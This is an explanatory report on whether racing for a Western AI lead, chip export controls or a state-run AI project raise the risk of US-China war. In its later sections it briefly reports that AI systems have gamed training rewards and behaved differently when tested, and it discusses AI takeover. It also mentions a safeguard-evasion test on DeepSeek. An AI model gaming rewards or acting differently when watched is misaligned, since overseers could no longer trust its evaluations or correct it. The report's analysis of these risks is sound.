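# Western AI Leadership and the Risk of Great-Power War

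## Why longtermists care about both AI leadership and great-power war

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did the most to make it known, with *The Precipice* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Their argument rests on how many people may live in the future. In his 2022 essay *The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill calculates that if humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, 99.5 percent of human experience still lies ahead, even if the population falls to a tenth of today's. Longtermists therefore give special weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential.

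Great-power war is direct war between major powers, in this report mainly the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Longtermists consider both great-power war and advanced AI to be among the main threats to the long-run future. To protect that future, some longtermists and AI safety researchers (people who study how to keep advanced AI under human control) want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI. Others think that trying to stay ahead endangers the future by making war more likely.

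### Why longtermists fear great-power war

World War II killed about 66 million people, and the next such war could be worse. *Great power conflict*, an assessment by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, explains why past wars are a poor guide to the size of the next. In a standard dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths, but the average is 334,000 because a few wars grew enormously. The means of destruction have also grown, with a world economy more than ten times larger than in 1945 and around 10,000 nuclear warheads.

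Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, but they have now gone some 80 years without a war. Nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy might have made war less likely. The long peace might also be luck, since at the old rate a peace of that length would occur about one time in five. Considering both this history and forecasts from 2023, 80,000 Hours estimates a roughly one in three chance of a great-power war before 2050.

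Most wars of that kind would leave many survivors. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to the battle-death data and estimated a chance of at least one in 3,300 that any given war would kill everyone, or about 1.5 percent over a century with 50 wars. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too high because the model extrapolates to wars more than a hundred times larger than World War II, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop long before then. The organization's own best guess is that war has between a 0.05 and a 2 percent chance of directly and seriously damaging the long-term future this century. The top of that range is forty times the bottom, so the estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

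In *The Precipice*, Ord called a great-power war within the decade "almost unthinkable". He was more worried by February 2024, when he gave the talk *The Precipice Revisited*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026 with no way to renew it. He had kept his estimate of the risk from nuclear war low partly because no known scientific pathway led from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow.

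War also matters to longtermists indirectly. Ord calls it an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises other existential risks whether or not it could destroy humanity by itself. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines a button that would guarantee no great-power war for a century, and estimates that pressing it would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, the reduction would be about one in sixty, or over one percentage point, which is far more than the risk he attributes to asteroids.

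The figure is a guess, and Ord offers no derivation for it. It also covers more than open fighting, since he includes the Cold War as a possible "cold example". He expects pressing the button to bring more international cooperation and less building of weapons, and hostility can prevent both even without fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought directly, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Cooperation also suffers in smaller ways, as when China broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 to protest American diplomacy over Taiwan. 80,000 Hours worries that governments in a tense world would neglect AI safety in order to develop the technology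 faster.

Some people think longtermists don't take war seriously enough. Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* argues that MacAskill considers war between great powers with nuclear or biological weapons but otherwise gives war too little thought. Ord partly agrees when it comes to effective altruists. He told 80,000 Hours that they tend to regard someone working on asteroids as one of their own, and someone trying to ease tensions between China and America as an outsider. A practical argument for this habit is that, by 80,000 Hours' rough estimate, reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than doing the same for a specific risk such as a biotech catastrophe. But raising the chance of war may be much easier than reducing it, and critics accuse the policies below of raising it.

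### Why it matters who builds advanced AI first

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. According to 80,000 Hours, a country that had either before its rivals could gain much faster economic growth, new weapons, better intelligence, and the power to win allies by sharing the benefits. Even a narrow capability, such as finding or disabling a rival's nuclear forces, could upset the balance between nuclear powers. In the extreme case, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

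Most foreign-policy thinkers would find that reason enough to care who gets there first. Longtermists have a further reason, which is that the result might be permanent. Besides extinction, Ord counts as an existential catastrophe what he described to the Los Angeles Review of Books as "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and humanity never escapes it. Past tyrannies have ended because rulers died, rivals defeated them or subjects rebelled. AI could weaken each of these checks. Machines that enforce a ruler's wishes do not die of old age, surveillance can expose a rebellion before it starts, and a regime with a decisive strategic advantage has no rival able to defeat it. MacAskill shares this worry, and in his essay he calls the outcome a "perpetual totalitarian dystopia". In his notes to What We Owe the Future, he writes that future technology could make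 totalitarianism last much longer, and states his interest in any way AI could lock in one set of values for good.

The view that the United States must be first goes a step further. MacAskill warns of "bad political actors" without naming a country. Those who favour American leadership add two claims that are open to dispute: that China is the authoritarian state best placed to build such systems, and that a democracy would use them better or at least give power back.

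Longtermists also worry about AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the future to AI systems whose goals differ from ours. MacAskill compares people in that position to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. A takeover would be just as bad whoever built the system, so the risk is a reason to want a particular country to lead only if some developers would be more careful than others, or if a large lead would give a careful developer time to slow down and test.

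MacAskill's essay raises both concerns within a few paragraphs. It warns that AI could help a tyranny entrench itself, and it calls for leaders with the courage to prevent arms races and wars between the great powers. In 2022 he could ask for protection against both dangers, but this is harder when protecting against tyranny seems to require joining the arms race.

### The three policies

Three policies are at issue, and people often support one while rejecting another.

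The first is racing to keep a lead. A lead is how far ahead one country's best AI systems are of another's, usually measured in months. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to keep the lead from shrinking. In 2023, Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* put Chinese language models one to three years behind American ones. By late 2026, the best openly released models were Chinese and trailed the leading American systems by some months.

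Chip restrictions aim to maintain the West's lead in AI by slowing China. Training and running AI takes computing power, which comes mostly from advanced chips. Export controls are government limits on selling these chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The United States introduced a broad set in October 2022. Ord describes their purpose as keeping the most advanced AI chips out of China and delaying a Chinese AI chip industry. A government can use these controls without speeding up AI development at home, so someone can support chip restrictions without supporting a race. In the same talk, Ord called the racing between AI companies bad. He discussed the chip controls separately, as part of a growth in government attention to AI that he thought was good on the whole.

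State control of frontier AI projects would move the most advanced development from competing private companies to a project that the government runs or closely directs. Supporters often have in mind the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They hope for tighter security against theft and a single authority able to order a halt, but a rival government might see the project as a weapons programme.

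Some proposals combine these elements. The best known is the entente strategy of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and then offer other countries benefits for accepting its terms.

### How a defensive policy can make war more likely

This can happen without anyone wanting war. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an example. American policymakers believed that the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear-capable missiles faster than they were, so they expanded their own programme to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead all along. According to Harvard International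 Review, the perception of falling behind had helped to drive a dangerous build-up. Soviet leaders, who really were behind, now faced a larger American force and had reason to enlarge theirs.

The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a missile is plainly a weapon and most uses of AI are civilian. This difference may increase the danger, since a government cannot easily tell how a rival intends to use its AI. If the government believes a decisive strategic advantage is near, it may not want to wait and see. 80,000 Hours points out that it might strike before its rival's gains arrive. This would be a preventive war, one started now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Promises of restraint may not help because of what scholars call the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

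### What would make the policies self-defeating

A policy can be provocative and still be worth having. For racing, chip restrictions or a state-run project to undercut their own aims, three things must all be true:

1. The policy raises the probability of great-power war. The increase has to come from the policy itself, since the United States and China could fight over Taiwan even if neither cared about AI. Supporters can deny that there is any increase, for instance by arguing that a clear lead deters attack.
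2. The increase is large enough to outweigh the dangers the policy reduces. On one side goes the added chance of war, multiplied by the chance that such a war would ruin the long-run future, directly or by raising other risks. On the other side goes whatever the policy takes off the chance of AI takeover and of lasting authoritarian rule. If racing leads developers to cut corners on safety, as Harvard International Review argues, there is less on that other side to outweigh.
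3. Some alternative does better. Almost any race looks bad next to an imagined world in which nobody competes over AI. If Washington stopped, though, Beijing might carry on. A critic therefore has to name a course that is really open, such as a negotiated limit or a narrower set of controls, and show that the total danger would be lower.

Ord's guess implies that removing the danger of great-power war would cut existential risk by about one in sixty. If existential risk rises in proportion to the danger of war, a policy that raised that danger by a fifth would add about one in three hundred. That increase has to be weighed against how much the same policy reduces the risk from AI.

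Some critics hold only the first of the three claims, that competition over AI makes war more likely. They could still think the extra danger is worth accepting. 80,000 Hours, for example, says that an AI race might increase the risk of conflict and cites the American chip controls as evidence of tension between the two countries, but it does not say that the controls do more harm than good. It is cautious about foreign policy in general, noting that specialists disagree even about when deterrence works and that few available actions are clearly positive.

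## The case for keeping a Western lead in AI

Much of the case for an American lead comes from people who also fear losing control of AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, covers the contest with China. Four months later Dario Amodei proposed his entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and in January 2025 he defended chip restrictions in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, used the same ideas to advise Washington in its policy paper *2028*.

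Proponents of a Western lead in AI argue that it could prevent permanent authoritarian rule, leave time for safety work, deter aggression, and bring better terms in negotiation. All four arguments depend on the same premises about AI and China.

### What the case assumes

The clearest statement of those premises comes from two opponents. Before attacking the view that a country should race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), reconstruct it from four assumptions:

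1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on which state gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI, or probably will.

This argument appeals to national self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral version, the one that matters to longtermists, also depends on the claim that a democracy would use such power better.

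If all of this is true, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone holds back, where only the order of the scores matters. Both countries do better if neither races than if both do. Yet each country scores higher by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

Aschenbrenner defended the fourth assumption in 2024, when many people thought export controls had already left China unable to compete. China could make chips of the same manufacturing generation as Nvidia's A100, an older but capable AI chip, and he estimated that they still gave a third to half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. He expected the largest computing clusters to run short of electricity before they ran short of chips, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating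 capacity as the United States has in total. China lacked the best algorithms, but he thought American laboratories guarded theirs so poorly that Chinese spies could steal them. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to secure the laboratories. Amodei puts export controls first because he considers chips the main bottleneck.

### The entente strategy

Amodei took the name from a paper that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was about to publish. He sees no strong reason to expect that AI will favour democracy by itself. It helps both sides in a conflict, and it seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, even if only for a time.

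To get this lead, the coalition would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and restrict its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, "the stick", and offer a share in AI's benefits, "the carrot", to every country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition than fighting "a superior foe". Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

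Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent campaigner on AI risk, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that the strategy is against America's security interests. Amodei denies wanting to keep China poor. In a note to his essay on export controls, he writes that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine, and that the goal is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

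Amodei wrote that essay because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models close to the American frontier at a lower cost, which many people took as proof that the export controls had failed. He estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older. Costs were falling for everyone, he argued, and companies were spending the savings on training smarter models, so demand for chips would keep rising. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

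The controls would therefore determine whether both countries had such AI. If China got its millions of chips, the world would be bipolar. Amodei thought China might then pull ahead, even from parity, because it could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses. If China didn't get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least temporarily, and the West's lead might last because AI can help to build better AI.

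### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic illustrates this contrast with two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects transformative AI. In the scenario it hopes for, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and extending their lead. American AI runs much of the world economy, and democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules for the technology. In the scenario it fears, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries, and Chinese state hackers get deeper into American infrastructure.

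The evidence for the 12-to-24-month target is mostly about compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chinese executives complain of a chip shortage. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and it can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

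By these figures, Huawei makes a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia makes, yet Anthropic itself estimated that Chinese models were only "several months" behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting around American restrictions. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of distillation attacks, in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services and train their own models on the answers. It wants Washington to close these routes and promote exports of American AI.

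Whether the target can be met depends on how much of China's progress relies on the loopholes. If most of it does, closing them could extend a lead of months to a year or more, but the gain would be much smaller if Chinese researchers would have come nearly as far anyway. Anthropic grants that they are talented and inventive, but it argues that finding better algorithms also takes compute, so a shortage of chips would eventually slow that work too. This is plausible but hard to test from outside. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so independent figures would help.

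The target came no closer in the following months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was again asking for tighter controls that same week because, it said, distillation was letting Chinese rivals rapidly close the gap.

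Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, argues in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that the choice of scenarios is a false dichotomy, since China could stay close without entrenching repression around the world. He also complains that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and his company now expects it in 2028. The timing matters because if AI's main effects on national power are ten years away, a lead of a year or two now is worth little, and China has time to build a chip industry that export controls can't restrict.

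### A lead to prevent permanent authoritarian rule

Like Ord and MacAskill, Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear that AI could make a tyranny permanent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei adds that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner expects that an army and police force of obedient robots would make both coups and revolts impossible.

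Both single out China because it has advanced AI and an authoritarian government that already practises mass surveillance. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications against ethnic minorities.

Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracies should appeal to longtermists, because he doesn't claim that American values are the right ones. He writes that he believes in freedom "because I don't know what the right values are". Unlike a permanent dictatorship, a free society can notice and correct its mistakes.

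This is also an argument against giving unchecked power to the United States. It might use its lead to dominate other countries, or its leaders might turn AI on their own citizens. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone will find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and places his hope in the American constitutional tradition. Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors most likely to abuse AI, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. Democracies have safeguards against using their armies and spies at home, but many of these depend on the cooperation of large numbers of people, and AI tools need only a few operators. He adds that some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode.

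His reply is to arm democracies with AI "carefully and within limits". He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs even though it can attack the body. According to the technology news site The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Supporters can also argue that although a democracy with a decisive advantage might abuse it, elections, courts and a free press offer some chance of reversing the abuse, and a better chance than China's system offers. This is a reasonable reply, as long as those institutions survive a period in which a few officials have enormous power and the government describes its situation as an emergency.

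A lead would also do less for people inside China than the argument suggests. The surveillance in Xinjiang did not need frontier AI. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario, China gets the capabilities of 2028 a year or two later, and the delay itself would not stop Beijing from using them at home. Amodei warns that even with a balance of power, the world could split into spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each regime repressing its own population. So the argument is strongest as a case for preventing a single regime from conquering or dominating the rest of the world. To prevent permanent repression within China, a lead would have to last a long time or produce a bargain that changed how the regime behaved.

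### A lead as time for safety work

For people whose main fear is AI takeover, the most important argument is that a country with a healthy lead can, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, "cash in" part of it for safety. He expects an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do the work of AI researchers and improve their successors very quickly. Developers might then need to stop for six months to check that they can still control the systems, or to move much of their compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still lead by a year and a half, but one only two months ahead would fall four months behind, and Aschenbrenner expects that it wouldn't stop.

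Some people who don't share his conclusion also think a close race is dangerous. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. If falling behind seemed unacceptable, officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic expects the same pressure to lead companies to release models without proper testing and to make governments hesitate to regulate.

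The argument for competing now and slowing down later, rather than slowing down at once, is that safety research may need advanced models, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this as one of the common arguments for racing. If it is right, six months spent studying systems near human level would be more useful than six months spent on weaker ones, so a country should save its lead until it has those systems.

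Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

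The gap is large but mostly concerns misuse by people. A model that refuses to help a terrorist could still escape its developers' control, and a laboratory that publishes no evaluations may run some privately. These figures are a good reason to worry about dangerous models spreading, but a much weaker reason to think an AI takeover is more likely to start in China.

A larger difficulty is that the leader may use its lead to go faster. In Anthropic's favourable scenario the lead is "growing", so nobody is using it up. Democracies use the time to write rules, but Anthropic doesn't describe any company stopping to do safety work, or say how much of the 12-to-24-month lead it would give up. Several American laboratories share the frontier in that scenario, so each would still have close competitors at home however far behind China was.

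Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams trade safety for speed. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at high ones. This shows that having fewer serious competitors isn't always safer, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because it doesn't address the size of the leader's advantage.

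Supporters have a good answer to the point about domestic competition, which is that a government can regulate the companies in its own territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a race to the bottom is much harder to restrain beyond a sovereign state's borders. If China were far behind, Washington could make every American laboratory slow down together without fearing that a rival would overtake them. Some supporters do want to use the lead to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI without giving up the American advantage. The lead makes slowing down easier, but a government would still need the political will to order it.

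### Superiority as deterrence

A state that expects to lose a war is unlikely to start one. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, an "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression".

Aschenbrenner says such an advantage would come from billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit decades of military research into a few years. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The coalition had roughly similar numbers, but its technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

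He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amodei is less certain, but also doubts that democracies could rely on their existing nuclear weapons if China had far better AI. AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let a state use surveillance and propaganda to take over others so gradually that they never had a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

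Anthropic and Ding disagree about how quickly a lead in models would become a lead in weapons. Anthropic writes that a regime could put a new capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that the source for this is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. In his research on earlier technologies, electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He expects similar delays with AI because organisations have to change how they work. When three OpenAI engineers built a product entirely with AI-written code, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad output, and an army would be far harder to reorganise. China is also not especially quick to adopt technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which counts against the fear that China would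 turn parity in models into military superiority.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter in war, and China is strong in several of them. Lax safety might even weaken the leader, because countries that build powerful AI without safeguards can give their adversaries new vulnerabilities to exploit (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

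The usual reply is that AI is unlike electricity because it can speed up its own development and adoption. Ding allows for this possibility but gives it little weight. It deserves more after 2026, given Amodei's report that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Some uses would also need few new weapons or factories. Aschenbrenner suggests, for example, that superhuman hacking alone might shut down an older military. Still, faster progress in software doesn't show how soon a navy could find every submarine or factories could produce a billion drones.

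If Ding is right, an American lead of a year or two would deter very little, but a Chinese lead of the same size would pose very little threat. If Aschenbrenner is right, an American lead might deter an attack once it exists, but a rival that expects it has a reason to act before then. American AI that could disable nuclear forces would threaten China's deterrent, just as Amodei fears Chinese AI would threaten America's.

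Aschenbrenner predicts that "at least initially, the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and explains in a note that states will want to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. He also sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race takes place during a world war. He still favours a large lead because he expects a close race to be worse, with each side repeatedly inventing weapons that upset the balance.

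Anthropic treats the subject much more briefly. It calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing", says that superiority deters, and hopes for peaceful relations with China. It discusses Chinese military modernisation and hacking at some length, but never considers whether Beijing might respond with force to falling 12 to 24 months behind. That is a serious omission in a policy meant to give one nuclear power a commanding advantage over another within two years. If Beijing believed the forecast, it would have to decide before 2028 how to respond.

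### Better terms in negotiation

None of these writers rules out agreements with China, but they think strength should come first. According to Anthropic, "the prospects for productive engagement are best" when America has a large advantage, which would give it leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest explanation of why agreement must wait. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. An AI treaty would lack this protection against cheating. If a few months' lead could be decisive, a country that cheated might win everything, and each side would race for fear that the other was cheating. He therefore wants to offer China a deal when it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence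 and safety norms in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs.

He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build the bomb. The comparison works for countries without weapons of their own, but less well for China, whose position is closer to the Soviet Union's. The Soviets got the bomb about four years after the United States, kept it, and negotiated their major arms treaties as a rough equal.

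Seeking superiority can also damage the talks it is supposed to help. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments one day want to use mechanisms built into the chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this harm, but he wants supporters to acknowledge it. The early reaction from Beijing was hostile. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the policy paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had advised tougher measures instead of dialogue. An angry newspaper article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept under pressure, and supporters would reply that Beijing has little reason to make concessions while it is catching up.

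The hardest problem for Aschenbrenner's deal is trust. It asks China to rely on an American promise of non-interference when the United States could break that promise without being punished. This is the commitment problem again, with the United States as the rising power. Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese leaders will accept because, once they know they cannot win, negotiating will be "their only option". But he also wants the offer to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI projects, so he knows they would have another option. They would have the strongest reason to attempt sabotage before the American lead became decisive, and under his plan the United States would not yet have made the offer.

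## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics think this danger is inherent in the race, and that no well-timed offer can remove it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race believe about superintelligence. They then argue that anyone who believes it should be afraid to race. They criticize proposals like that of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in November 2024 advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

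### The Manhattan Trap

Their argument about war has six steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to defeat a rival's nuclear forces.
2. Other states know this, and they put their own survival first.
3. China and Russia would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence.
4. They could stop the project only before it succeeded, because afterwards no military response would work.
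5. They might expect a limited attack on data centres and chip factories to stay limited, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war.
6. Racing therefore brings a significant risk of great-power war.

So the beliefs that make a race seem necessary also make it dangerous. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, but they don't think any of them justifies racing.

Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. They would then have no reason to attack, but they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would lose its defensive reason to race. Alternatively, the United States might keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because a rival could watch the data centres, the power use, the supply chains and the researchers, and Soviet spies stole secrets even from the original Manhattan Project. Finally, a rival might hold off attacking because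 it expected to win the race. That would be plausible only if the race were very close, and then nobody could spare time for safety.

Spying creates a further dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American project helps China to build superintelligence too. If security is good enough to stop them, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Gathering the work at a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his most urgent recommendation is to secure the laboratories.

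Katzke and Futerman too quickly dismiss the case in which a rival overlooks superintelligence. A government can overlook it today and understand it in five years, and the United States might want to be far ahead by then. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a new Manhattan Project would alert the rival. That is plausible for a public programme funded by Congress, but less so for companies that keep improving their products.

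The argument is also conditional, since it gives a reason to fear a race only to people who accept its first two steps. The fifth step, about how leaders would judge an attack on a nuclear power, needs evidence that the argument doesn't supply. Even some opponents of racing have doubts about that step. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they don't rule it out.

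### Losing the race, or stumbling into war

The three risks in the title of that paper are losing the race, causing a war, and losing control of AI. Losing the race gets the least attention, but supporters of racing need to take it seriously. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. If China isn't yet trying to build superintelligence, which is disputed, an American race to build it could create the competitor that Washington fears.

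Rendall and colleagues also describe ways that war could start without a planned attack on an AI project. Spies and satellites can count missiles and planes, but AI capability has to be measured with imprecise tests. Two countries might each enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one might not know that enemy hackers had compromised its systems. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that feared losing its nuclear forces might let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that swarms of small drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. The victim might then threaten or use military force to stop the attacks, which would raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

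The political scientist Sarah Kreps also worries about uncertainty, but concludes that faster development might make the world more stable. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what the technology will do and may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that unrestrained competition is already making developers cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

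Kreps's argument is strongest if the arrival of AGI settles how powerful the technology is. In an intelligence explosion it would settle very little, because governments would have to judge the power of each new generation of AI again, with even less time to do so.

### Racing towards something nobody can control

Max Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy would hold even if no country ever attacked another. In *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line. He considers the AI race a suicide race because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it.

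Tegmark thinks much of what companies call alignment only teaches a language model not to say harmful things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also points out that regulators require companies to quantify the failure rate of far less dangerous technology, such as jet engines, for which the rate is now below 0.0001 percent per hour. No AI company can offer a comparable figure for AGI.

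He proposes that countries develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, and hold back AGI until its makers can meet a safety standard. He thinks both governments would impose such standards without a treaty, because neither American leaders nor the Chinese Communist Party want a machine to remove them from power. Once each had restrained its own companies, both would want to restrain everyone else's.

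Much depends on how likely control is to fail, and there is evidence that current methods are unreliable. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to earn the rewards used in training, and that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These findings justify serious concern, but they don't show that AGI would almost certainly escape control, which is close to what a suicide race requires.

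Readers raised this problem when Tegmark posted his essay on the forum LessWrong. If control might succeed, a government could rationally accept some risk of takeover to avoid losing to its rival. It could also enforce safety standards on companies while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Another reader objected that nobody knows how much risk a general-purpose assistant carries, and that calling tool AI "controllable" doesn't settle the question.

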